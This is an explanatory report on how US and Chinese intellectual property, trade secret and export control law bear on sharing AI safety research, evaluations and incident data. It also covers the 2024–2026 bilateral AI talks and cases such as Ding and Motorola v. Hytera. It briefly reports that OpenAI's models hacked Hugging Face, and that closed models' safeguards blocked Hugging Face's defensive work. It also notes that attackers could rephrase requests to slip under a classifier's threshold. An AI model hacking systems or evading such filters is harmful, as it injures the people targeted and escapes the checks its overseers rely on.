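# Intellectual Property Law and US–China Cooperation on AI Safety

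## What could be shared, and what the law protects

Intellectual property law gives inventors, authors and firms rights over things that others could otherwise copy, such as machines, texts, programs and secret recipes. AI safety is the work of finding out how advanced AI systems can cause harm and preventing it. Intellectual property law matters to AI safety because private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems and hold much of the knowledge about how those systems fail. If a laboratory in one country finds a way to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, people in both countries are safer when laboratories in the other country use it too. But the first laboratory may own the method or be keeping it secret.

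The two governments have been discussing AI safety and intellectual property at the same time. Before Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time) and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda. American agencies accuse Chinese firms of building models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of American models. Any proposal to share safety knowledge therefore comes up during a dispute over knowledge that Chinese firms are accused of taking.

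### The material

Safety research consists of methods for making AI systems safer, the code that implements them, and the easily overlooked record of what did not work. If a laboratory learns that a certain kind of training hides a dangerous ability without removing it, sharing that finding could save another laboratory months of work. But journals tend not to publish failures, and a company has some reason to let its rivals repeat them.

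A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Sharing one can mean letting a foreign tester use the model, handing over the test itself (questions, simulated environments, scoring rules), or reporting the results. A company can do one of these without the others. It may report a score but withhold the questions, often because once they circulate, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score is no longer a good measure of the model.

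Incident data is information about an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. For example, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, in the summer of 2026. A useful record would set out what the models did and in what order, which defences failed, and when somebody noticed. The developer and the victim each have a different part of that record.

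### The rights

A patent is an exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention that is new, not obvious and capable of practical use. It normally lasts twenty years from filing. In return, the applicant must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and patent offices normally publish the application after eighteen months. Anyone may then read about the invention, but the patent restricts its use by everyone else in the country that granted it, including someone who later arrives at the same invention independently.

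Copyright covers the way an author expresses something, such as the wording of a paper or the source code of a program, but not the ideas, methods or facts expressed. Authors get it automatically when they create the work, whether they publish or not, and it lasts for decades. It applies to everyone but restricts only copying and adapting, so a programmer can write a different program to do the same job without infringing the first author's copyright.

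A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Protection can last indefinitely, but it ends if the information is published. The law prohibits only misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing the information by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. American and Chinese law test for misappropriation in somewhat different ways. Someone who works out the same information independently may use it freely. Trade secret law is often the only protection for know-how, the practical knowledge of how to make something work.

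Most private sharing depends on contract, which is not an intellectual property right. Two parties can promise each other secrecy in a nondisclosure agreement, one can permit the other to use a patent or a program (a licence), and a company can attach terms of service to an online model. A contract can cover information that no intellectual property right protects, and the parties decide whether it calls for secrecy or publication, but it binds only them. If a tester in Beijing signs a nondisclosure agreement with a company in San Francisco and then passes the file to a friend, the company has a contract claim against the tester but needs trade secret law to pursue the friend.

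Patents, copyright and trade secrets limit what other people may do without the owner's permission, but leave the owner free to share. An export control, which is a state's restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, stops the owner as well. Intellectual property law affects an owner's willingness to share more indirectly, mainly through what the owner could lose if the recipient passes the material on.

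### One country at a time

All these rights are territorial, so each country grants and enforces its own. An American patent doesn't restrict what an engineer does in Shenzhen. The owner would need a Chinese patent, which requires a separate application to the Chinese patent office. Copyright is simpler in practice because both countries belong to the Berne Convention, a treaty under which each member automatically protects works from the others. Even so, a Chinese court applies Chinese copyright law to copying in China.

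TRIPS, the World Trade Organization agreement that sets minimum standards for protecting intellectual property, narrows the differences between US and Chinese law. It has applied to China since China joined the organization in December 2001. Members must offer patents in all fields of technology, with some permitted exclusions, for at least twenty years from filing. They must protect computer programs as literary works and let holders of secret commercial information take legal action to stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing it dishonestly. They generally may not treat foreign owners worse than their own nationals. Members may exceed the minimum and write their own procedures, so the same file can have stronger protection in one country than in the other.

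TRIPS requires governments to protect information but not to share any. Article 73 also lets each government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. TRIPS therefore does not prevent a state from keeping an AI incident secret.

### A classifier, taken apart

Suppose an American company screens requests to its chatbot with a classifier, a smaller model that scores each request from 0 to 1 for how likely the user is to be seeking help with a weapon. The classifier blocks any request that scores above 0.8. The company publishes a paper describing the approach and keeps the rest in-house.

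By publishing the paper, the company permanently gives up any trade secret in the idea in both countries. Copyright limits how a Chinese laboratory may reproduce the paper's text and diagrams, but the laboratory may build what they describe unless a Chinese patent covers it. Whether the company can get that patent depends partly on whether it files before publishing. American law lets inventors file up to a year after they publish. China's six-month grace period covers only a few listed circumstances, which do not include posting an ordinary paper online. A company that publishes first can therefore end up with an American patent but no chance of a Chinese one. If it files in the United States even a day before publishing, it has twelve months to file in China and keep the earlier date. It must still convince each patent office that it has invented a technical solution rather than an abstract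 idea or a mental rule, which is often difficult for software.

Copyright protects the code from the moment the programmers write it, and trade secret law also protects it for as long as the company keeps it private. If the company releases the code, trade secret protection ends and the licence sets the terms of use. It is unsettled whether copyright covers the classifier's trained parameters, the numbers that it learned from data, because no person wrote them. Companies therefore rely on secrecy and contract to protect them.

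The training data might be a few hundred thousand requests, each labeled dangerous or harmless. Copyright can cover examples that employees wrote, and the collection as a whole if selecting and arranging it took some creativity. Trade secret law probably protects more of it, since a competitor would pay to have it. Even without these rights, the company would hesitate to share the data. Some of the examples may come from customers' conversations, which privacy law and the company's own promises restrict, and the dangerous ones list questions that a weapon-maker might ask.

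The threshold, 0.8, is a number, so copyright does not protect it and nobody could patent it by itself. It may be a trade secret if its secrecy has commercial value, which is arguable. Security is a better reason for the company to hide it, because an attacker who knew the threshold and could estimate the scores would know to rephrase a request until it scored below 0.8.

Other developers would like to know how well a given threshold works, because safeguards can block the wrong people. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against the hack. The models' safeguards blocked the team, which then turned to an open-source model from China, Roytburg reported. A company's test results would show how often such mistakes happen. They might show, for example, that its classifier stops 97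 of every 100 dangerous requests and wrongly stops 4 of every 1,000 harmless ones. These figures are facts, so copyright protects the report that contains them but not the figures themselves. They may count as a trade secret while the company keeps them private, since a rival could use them to learn where the product is weak. If an outside tester produced the figures, the tester's contract will usually determine whether they can be shared abroad.

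Apart from the published idea, secrecy and contracts provide most of the protection in this example. Patents matter less than public debate about technology might suggest, at least until a patented method becomes part of a standard that everyone has to follow.

### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to such talks when they met near San Francisco the previous November. The delegations exchanged views on risk, and the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The meeting produced no agreement, and there was no second round under Biden. However, the two presidents affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

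President Donald Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026 with a modest agreement that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the first round had followed the habits of diplomacy and scientific exchange, whereas trade negotiators were coordinating the new one. The analysis predicted that the talks would lean towards trade questions, including export controls.

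The next meeting only partly confirmed this. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides announced no agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that they had left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

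The two countries reached agreement within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list. The seventh item establishes an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published nearly the same text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. The White House version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by" November. Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents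 would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Intellectual property was expected to be prominent, but none of the eight items mentions it.

Bessent described a wider agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to use a coming meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Only the US government had voiced this expectation.

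The leaders met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, but what they agreed is less clear. In the official Chinese account, carried in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation. The only agreement in that account is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. American statements went further. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports Bessent's statement on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump told journalists the same day that he and Xi would develop joint guardrails, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп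 сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). The Chinese account contains neither commitment, so for now both are best treated as American reports of an understanding.

As of early December 2026, no later meeting has taken place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The talks have dealt very unevenly with the material that could be shared. The two sides have agreed on a channel for incident data, but it still has no public terms. On evaluations, Bessent expects an exchange about testing methods. Safety research is covered only by the general promise to exchange views.

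### The question in exact form

To judge how much intellectual property law limits what the two countries share, it is better to take one item at a time and ask whether they would share it if the intellectual property rule were different and everything else stayed the same, including export controls, state secrecy, commercial and military rivalry, and the danger of the information itself. Looking at the whole relationship at once makes it easy to mistakenly blame intellectual property for everything the countries do not share, or to dismiss it because rivalry explains so much.

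The company would almost certainly keep the classifier's threshold secret even if trade secret law were abolished, because attackers would still want it. A change in the law could increase or reduce sharing of the test results. If the company withholds them from a Chinese tester because it doubts that a Chinese court would protect them after a leak, a stronger rule would lead it to share them. But if it already shares them under a promise of confidentiality that it trusts a court to enforce, a weaker rule would end the sharing.

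## Trade secrets in American and Chinese law

If a foreign tester leaks a company's confidential results, the company may have to persuade a court in the tester's country that the results were a trade secret and that somebody misappropriated them. The United States and China define trade secrets and misappropriation in much the same way. They differ more in how an owner proves a claim, and winning in one country does not guarantee payment in the other.

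### The American statutes

Congress put most federal trade secret law into one short chapter of the criminal code. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made it a crime to steal trade secrets, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue in federal court. Nearly every state also has its own trade secret law.

The US federal definition of a trade secret covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, as long as its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because it is secret. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, this value may be "actual or potential", so a laboratory's information can qualify even if the laboratory sells nothing that uses it.

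Under the same section of the U.S. Code (2021), improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. They do not include independent derivation or reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to work out how its maker built it. The owner can also sue a person or firm it never dealt with if they use a secret that they know, or have reason to know, came through someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy.

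A court can order the defendant to stop and to pay damages. The version of the chapter published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, also lets the court send federal officers in "extraordinary circumstances" to seize the material without warning the defendant. The owner must show, among other things, that the defendant would otherwise hide or destroy the material. The court must hold a hearing within seven days.

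The 2016 Act also gives some whistleblowers immunity. An individual may disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, but solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to Chinese officials. It also does not cover an engineer who tells a federal agency that a model is dangerous but does not suspect that anyone has broken the law.

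### The Chinese statutes

China has no separate trade secret act. It relies mainly on the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, supplemented by the Civil Code, labour law and Criminal Law, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. The legislature last revised the Anti-Unfair Competition Law in June 2025, effective 15 October. Article 10, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), covers information that is unknown to the public, has commercial value, and is subject to "corresponding confidentiality measures" taken by its holder. The law forbids much the same acts as American law, including bribery, hacking and breach of confidence. A third party that uses a secret is also liable if it knew or should have known of the wrongdoing.

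Much of the practical detail now comes from rules that the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's national market regulator, issued on 24 February 2026. They took effect on 1 June and replaced rules from 1995 that China Briefing described as suited to paper drawings and printed customer lists. Many commentators call the new rules "regulations", but China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) objects that regulations are a different kind of instrument. The new rules are departmental rules, which rank below regulations.

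China's new rules list data, algorithms and code among the technical information that can be a trade secret, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026). Under the rules, data from failed experiments can also have commercial value, for example by shortening later research. American courts have reached the same result without an explicit provision. A laboratory's record of failed safety methods can therefore be a trade secret in both countries.

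Chinese law also permits independent development and taking apart a product obtained through public channels. That wording fits radios and engines better than AI models used over the internet, and the dispute over distillation is partly about whether querying such a model counts as taking it apart.

### What China promised in 2020

On 15 January 2020 the two governments signed the Phase One trade agreement, a truce in their tariff war. Articles 1.3 to 1.9 deal with trade secrets. China agreed to hold individuals as well as companies liable, to cover hacking and breaches of confidence, and to shift the burden of proof onto the defendant once the owner has produced reasonable evidence. It agreed to treat the attempted use of a secret as urgent enough to justify a preliminary injunction, and to stop making owners prove actual losses before the police investigate. It also agreed to punish at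 least theft, fraud and hacking as crimes, and to forbid officials and their outside experts from disclosing secrets that companies submit. The United States affirmed that its law already did the equivalent.

Some of this was already Chinese law. An amendment in April 2019 had shifted the burden of proof, according to NPC Observer, a website that tracks the Chinese legislature. China carried out the promise about police investigations in December 2020 by amending the Criminal Law to require serious circumstances instead of serious losses. The same amendment added article 219-1, which made it an offence to pass trade secrets to foreigners. The agreement did not require this.

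China IPR argues that domestic economic change drives Chinese reform at least as much as foreign demands do. The new offence and the 2026 rules both fit that view. The rules followed at least ten years of work on a revision, and they protect Chinese firms that now have their own algorithms to lose.

The Phase One agreement has no independent tribunal. If officials cannot settle a complaint, the complaining government may suspend some of its own obligations, and the other government's main recourse is to withdraw. In October 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into whether China had kept its commitments under the agreement.

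### Proof and remedies

Trade secret cases are hard to prove because most of the evidence is usually inside the defendant's company. In American courts, the owner of the secret carries the burden of proof throughout, but it can use discovery to make the defendant hand over emails, code and training logs, and to question the defendant's engineers under oath. Judges often restrict access to the most sensitive files to outside lawyers and experts.

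Chinese courts have nothing as extensive as American discovery. Each side mainly gathers its own evidence, though it can ask the court to preserve particular documents or order the other side to produce them. Article 39 compensates by shifting the burden of proof. Once an owner has shown that it took confidentiality measures and has reasonably indicated an infringement, the defendant must prove that the information was not a trade secret. The defendant must prove that it did not infringe if the owner also shows either that the defendant had access to the secret and used substantially the same information, or that the defendant has disclosed the secret or may do so.

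In China, a trade secret owner can also complain to the market regulator, whose officials can enter premises, copy records and seize property. Under the 2026 rules, they may presume infringement if the accused party had access to the secret and its information is substantially the same, which makes the owner's case easier to prove, according to Hogan Lovells' *China updates administrative trade secret protection*. The regulator cannot award damages, but it can fine the infringer and order it to delete the secret and stop using it, generally until the information is no longer secret.

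These presumptions would help an AI laboratory less than a maker of machine parts. An expert can measure a part, but can rarely work out a model's training recipe from the finished model. The laboratory would need a leaked document or a witness to show that two recipes were substantially the same. A plaintiff in an American court also needs some factual basis to sue, but can then obtain much of the remaining evidence through discovery.

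| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | The owner's loss plus any further gain to the defendant, or a reasonable royalty | The owner's loss or the infringer's profit |
| Deliberate cases | Up to twice the ordinary damages on top | One to five times the ordinary amount, if serious |
| Loss and profit hard to determine | A reasonable royalty | Up to RMB 5 million (about $700,000) |
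| Regulator's fine | None | RMB 100,000 to 5 million |
| Prison for theft | Up to 10 years | Up to 3 years, or 3 to 10 if especially serious |
| Prison for passing secrets abroad | Up to 15 years, if meant or known to benefit a foreign government or its agent | Up to 5 years, or more than 5 if serious, for any foreign recipient |

China's RMB 5 million cap on damages is low for a method that may have cost far more to develop, but it applies only when a court cannot calculate damages from the owner's losses or the infringer's profits. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court ordered the carmaker WM Motor to pay its rival Geely about RMB 640 million for stealing Geely's technology.

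### Passing secrets abroad: the Ding case

American and Chinese statutes differ sharply on what makes sending a trade secret abroad a more serious crime. To prove economic espionage, American prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. They failed to show this in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

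Ding joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to trial evidence described in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material described the hardware and software that Google's data centres used to train large AI models. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government and wrote that he planned to help China reach internationally competitive computing power.

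In January 2026 a San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The judge, Vince Chhabria, had earlier refused to dismiss the espionage charges, ruling that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended or knew. On 20 August Chhabria found their evidence insufficient and threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

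On 1 September Ding received a light sentence: a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittals, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

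Chinese prosecutors would not have had the same difficulty in the reverse case, because Article 219-1 does not require a foreign government to benefit. It applies to anyone who steals, buys or unlawfully provides a trade secret for an organisation or person outside the mainland. An engineer who took a Beijing laboratory's files to a start-up in California would commit the offence even if the US government knew nothing about it.

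Article 219-1 does not prevent the laboratory from sharing its own secrets, because a transfer approved by the owner is not unlawful under trade secret law. But an employee in Beijing who sends unpublished safety results to an American researcher without permission could go to prison, even if neither of them makes any money. The ordinary American theft offence would probably not cover an American employee who sent such results to a Chinese researcher, because it requires an intent to benefit someone economically and an intent or knowledge that the owner will be harmed. Economic espionage has neither requirement, so an American employee who sent the results to a Chinese state institute could face that heavier charge.

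### Secrets in officials' hands

A company that submits a model for testing or reports an incident may have to give trade secrets to a government. American federal officials who disclose them without legal authority commit a crime, and their agencies may withhold them from people who file freedom-of-information requests. In China, articles 19 and 37 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law require officials who investigate unfair competition to keep the secrets they learn, and those who do not can be punished. Article 1.9 of the Phase One trade agreement is broader, because it covers all levels of government and limits demands for confidential information to what officials need.

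The two countries' exceptions are less alike. Under China's 2026 rules, it is generally not an infringement to disclose a trade secret to state bodies, in accordance with the law, to expose crime, safeguard national security or protect the public interest. If a Chinese evaluator passed an American laboratory's recipe to a ministry on one of those grounds, the laboratory might have no trade secret claim against the evaluator. The American immunity for whistleblowers covers only disclosures about suspected violations of law. But the American chapter exempts any "otherwise lawful activity" by a US government body, so a Chinese laboratory could not use the chapter to stop an American agency that had legal authority to take the file.

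Foreign companies also worry about the Chinese regulator's powers of inspection. Faegre Drinker's *China Issued New Regulations to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026) advises multinationals to prepare in case officials use those powers against their Chinese affiliates. The officials would have a duty to keep secret whatever they found, so the affiliate's remaining concern would be whether they honoured it.

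### Conduct abroad: Motorola v. Hytera

American trade secret law can reach conduct that takes place almost entirely in other countries. The leading case concerns Motorola Solutions and Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Hytera hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who took thousands of technical documents and source code with them. Hytera used the material to build competing radios that it sold around the world. The dispute has been in the courts since 2017, as Taft's *Federal Court Says Trade Secrets Protections Do Not Stop at the Border* recounts.

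A Chicago jury awarded Motorola $765 million against Hytera in 2020. The trial court later cut this to $544 million, with $408 million for trade secrets and $136 million for copyright, according to IP Update's *Message Received*. On appeal, Hytera conceded liability but argued that Motorola should not receive damages for sales outside the United States.

In July 2024 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld Motorola's trade secret award against Hytera. The Defend Trade Secrets Act applies to conduct abroad if someone commits an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States, and Hytera had marketed the radios at American trade shows. The opinion, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, did not require Motorola to connect particular foreign sales to those shows. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit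 Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* explains that the court rejected the foreign copyright damages because Motorola had not proved an infringement in the United States that could support them.

Some American scholars think the court went too far. *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024) argues that the ruling conflicts with the Supreme Court's concerns about applying American law abroad, and expresses surprise at how easily the judges extended a provision on the reach of the criminal offences to civil lawsuits. Courts in other parts of the country may disagree, but for now the decision lets a trade secret owner sue for worldwide losses on the basis of a small act in the United States.

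The case also became a contest between American and Chinese courts. Hytera asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its redesigned radios did not infringe Motorola's rights. In April 2024 the American trial judge held Hytera in contempt for continuing that case against her orders, fined it $1 million a day and barred it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world. Hytera moved to withdraw the Shenzhen case, and the appeals court suspended the penalties. In January 2025 Hytera pleaded guilty in a related criminal prosecution. The American court had influence over Hytera because the company had an international business to protect, and it would have less influence over a firm that sells only in China.

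### A leaked recipe

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco wants an evaluator in Beijing to check a new safety method. The laboratory provides the training recipe, which lists the data mixture, the order of the training stages and the settings used in each. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement. Six months later, an engineer tells the laboratory that a firm in Hangzhou is training its own model with the recipe.

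The laboratory's simplest claim is against the evaluator for breach of contract. If their agreement requires arbitration in, say, Singapore, the laboratory can ask a Chinese court to enforce the award, because China has joined the New York Convention, the treaty on foreign arbitral awards. But the Hangzhou firm signed no agreement, so the laboratory needs trade secret law to stop it.

The laboratory could sue in California under the Defend Trade Secrets Act only if someone had acted in the United States to further the misappropriation and the court had jurisdiction over the firm. The *Motorola* ruling would help the laboratory if the firm had promoted its model to American customers, but the laboratory would probably have no American case if the firm had stayed in the Chinese market.

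Even a good American case would be slow. The laboratory would have to deliver the court papers through the Chinese authorities under another treaty, which can take many months. US prosecutors had similar trouble with the Pangang Group companies, which are owned by the Chinese state. They spent years trying to serve summonses on the companies and abandoned the economic espionage case after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The dispute helped prompt a change in the rules on serving foreign organisations in criminal cases, but the change does not ensure that a defendant will appear in court.

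China's Data Security Law would also obstruct discovery, because it forbids organisations to give a foreign court data stored in China without official approval. An American judge could penalise the Hangzhou firm for failing to produce its training logs, but the penalty would matter only if the firm had money or customers within the judge's reach.

The laboratory might win and still collect nothing, because the two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts can enforce foreign judgments on the basis of reciprocity, and a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in 2017. The Supreme People's Court issued guidance at the end of 2021 that made this easier, but it excludes intellectual property and unfair competition cases. The laboratory should therefore expect to collect only from assets outside China. It could not easily block the product at the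 American border either. The US International Trade Commission can exclude goods made with stolen trade secrets, but a federal appeals court held in 2015 that this power does not cover digital transmissions, so the commission could not block a model that arrives over the internet.

A Chinese court would be the better place to sue the firm, since it could both order the firm to stop and enforce its own judgment. The laboratory would bring the signed agreement, records of the file transfer and any messages between the evaluator and the firm. It would also need evidence that the two recipes matched. If it had planted a few odd but harmless settings in the document, and the same settings turned up in Hangzhou, the firm would have difficulty explaining them. Once the laboratory showed access and substantial sameness, article 39 would shift the burden of proof to the firm. The laboratory could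 also complain to the market regulator and later ask to use the results of an inspection in court.

To do any of this, the laboratory would have to describe the recipe to Chinese judges or officials, and perhaps to an outside appraiser. It would also have to trust them to rule against a local AI company that the city government might be eager to support.

### The same leak with the nationalities reversed

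Suppose the laboratory is in Beijing, the evaluator is in San Francisco and the third firm is in Seattle. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects foreign owners too, and the misconduct takes place in the United States. The Chinese laboratory could sue both the evaluator and the firm in American courts, obtain the firm's training logs through discovery, and enforce a judgment there. The firm would also be entitled to discovery. If Chinese law prevented the laboratory from handing over its records, the judge could penalise the laboratory or even dismiss its claim.

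It could also sue in China. Article 40 of the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers conduct abroad that harms Chinese businesses, and China IP Law Update warned that it might inadvertently apply to foreign entities. An American statute allows a party to a foreign lawsuit to ask a federal court for evidence held in the United States. Many American states enforce foreign money judgments that meet basic standards of fairness, and California does not require reciprocity. In 2009 a federal court there enforced a Chinese judgment of about $6.5 million against an American helicopter maker. But an American court might refuse to enforce the multiplied part of a Chinese damages award if it regarded that part as a penalty.

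On paper, then, the Chinese laboratory has the easier route to compensation. It may still hesitate to sue, because it would have to put its case to an American jury while the US government was publicly accusing Chinese AI companies of theft.

### American complaints and Chinese replies

The US Trade Representative has complained for years that Chinese courts demand too much documentary evidence, rarely grant preliminary injunctions and award too little to deter theft, and that Chinese agencies require companies to disclose too much. The State Department estimates that such theft costs American industry billions of dollars a year. On 19 October 2026 the department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, on MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had given it seed money, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit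 from significant theft of American trade secrets, and it does not require proof that the thief meant to help a foreign government. The US government could therefore act against the companies even though the judge had acquitted Ding of espionage two months earlier.

China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", ABC News reported. The ministry attributed the country's progress in AI to long-term basic research, continuous investment and independent innovation, and denied that stolen secrets had contributed. Chinese officials also object to what they call long-arm jurisdiction, the application of American law to conduct in China. In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules that allow countermeasures against countries that use intellectual property disputes as a pretext to contain China.

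Neither government's account is complete. The ministry's statement about Chinese AI as a whole does not address the evidence that convinced a jury that Ding stole from Google. But the acquittals undercut any claim that his theft proves a state operation. The objection to long-arm jurisdiction is also weaker because article 40 gives Chinese law a similar reach.

Changing China's statutes would resolve only some of the American complaints. Legislation could raise the cap on damages or expand discovery. But Chinese law already defines trade secrets, holds third parties liable and authorizes injunctions in much the same way as American law, so complaints about those subjects are mostly about how judges and officials apply it. A laboratory that doubts their independence can avoid some of the risk by choosing arbitrators in a third country. However, no contract can stop a Chinese or American evaluator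 from obeying its own government's lawful demand for the laboratory's confidential information.

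## Export controls and state secrets compared with intellectual property

Export controls and secrecy laws also bind owners, and only the state can lift those prohibitions. An owner that waives its intellectual property rights may therefore still be unable to share what it owns.

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments each stopped a company from supplying technology, even though the company owned it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate out its foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. In April, China's state planning agency ruled against Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that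 had moved from China to Singapore. Meta had offered between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, and Manus gave up the sale in August, according to 荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026).

Some state prohibitions arise from intellectual property. The State Department imposed sanctions on Linwei Ding's company for his theft of Google's files, and Google could not lift them even if it forgave him. Patent law in both countries also prohibits inventors from applying abroad to patent an invention made at home until the government clears it on security grounds.

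### Published and unpublished information

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use something. The regulations do not apply to published information, which the public can get and share without restriction. Posting information on an ordinary website or presenting it at an open conference counts as publishing it. Authors may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors or reviewers if they intend to publish it. These exclusions have a few exceptions, mainly for encryption software and files for printing guns.

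A similar exclusion covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The exclusion still applies if a company sponsoring the research checks the draft for patentable inventions or its own confidential information, but not if the researchers let the sponsor decide whether to publish the results. It also does not cover confidential material that a company lends the researchers. Under this exclusion, a professor in California can discuss unfinished results with a colleague in Beijing if they plan to publish, but cannot forward a company's private model weights (the trained parameters).

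The owner's choice between secrecy and publication affects whether export law applies. An American company can post a safety method online without a licence, but if it has kept the method secret, it may need a licence to email it to a Chinese company.

The regulations apply to unpublished information but often do not require a licence. Whether they do depends on what the information is, who will receive it and how they will use it. Most safety methods match no entry on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of sensitive items, and so fall into a residual category called EAR99. A company can generally send them to a civilian laboratory in China without a licence, unless it knows that the laboratory will use them for a purpose such as military intelligence.

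Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule exempts releases to US permanent residents. It rarely matters for an EAR99 safety method, since an American company could send the method to China anyway.

### The Entity List

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which nobody may supply controlled items without a licence. For most Chinese organisations on it, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including EAR99 information. Officials usually presume that they will refuse a licence application.

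Several of these organisations work on AI safety:

- Zhipu, a model developer that the department listed in January 2025, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul the previous year.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute listed in March 2025, had co-hosted a meeting in 2024 at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI development.
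- The Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, listed in December 2022, houses a laboratory dedicated to AI safety.
- Beihang University, on the list since 2001, has researchers who study attacks on AI models and defences against them.

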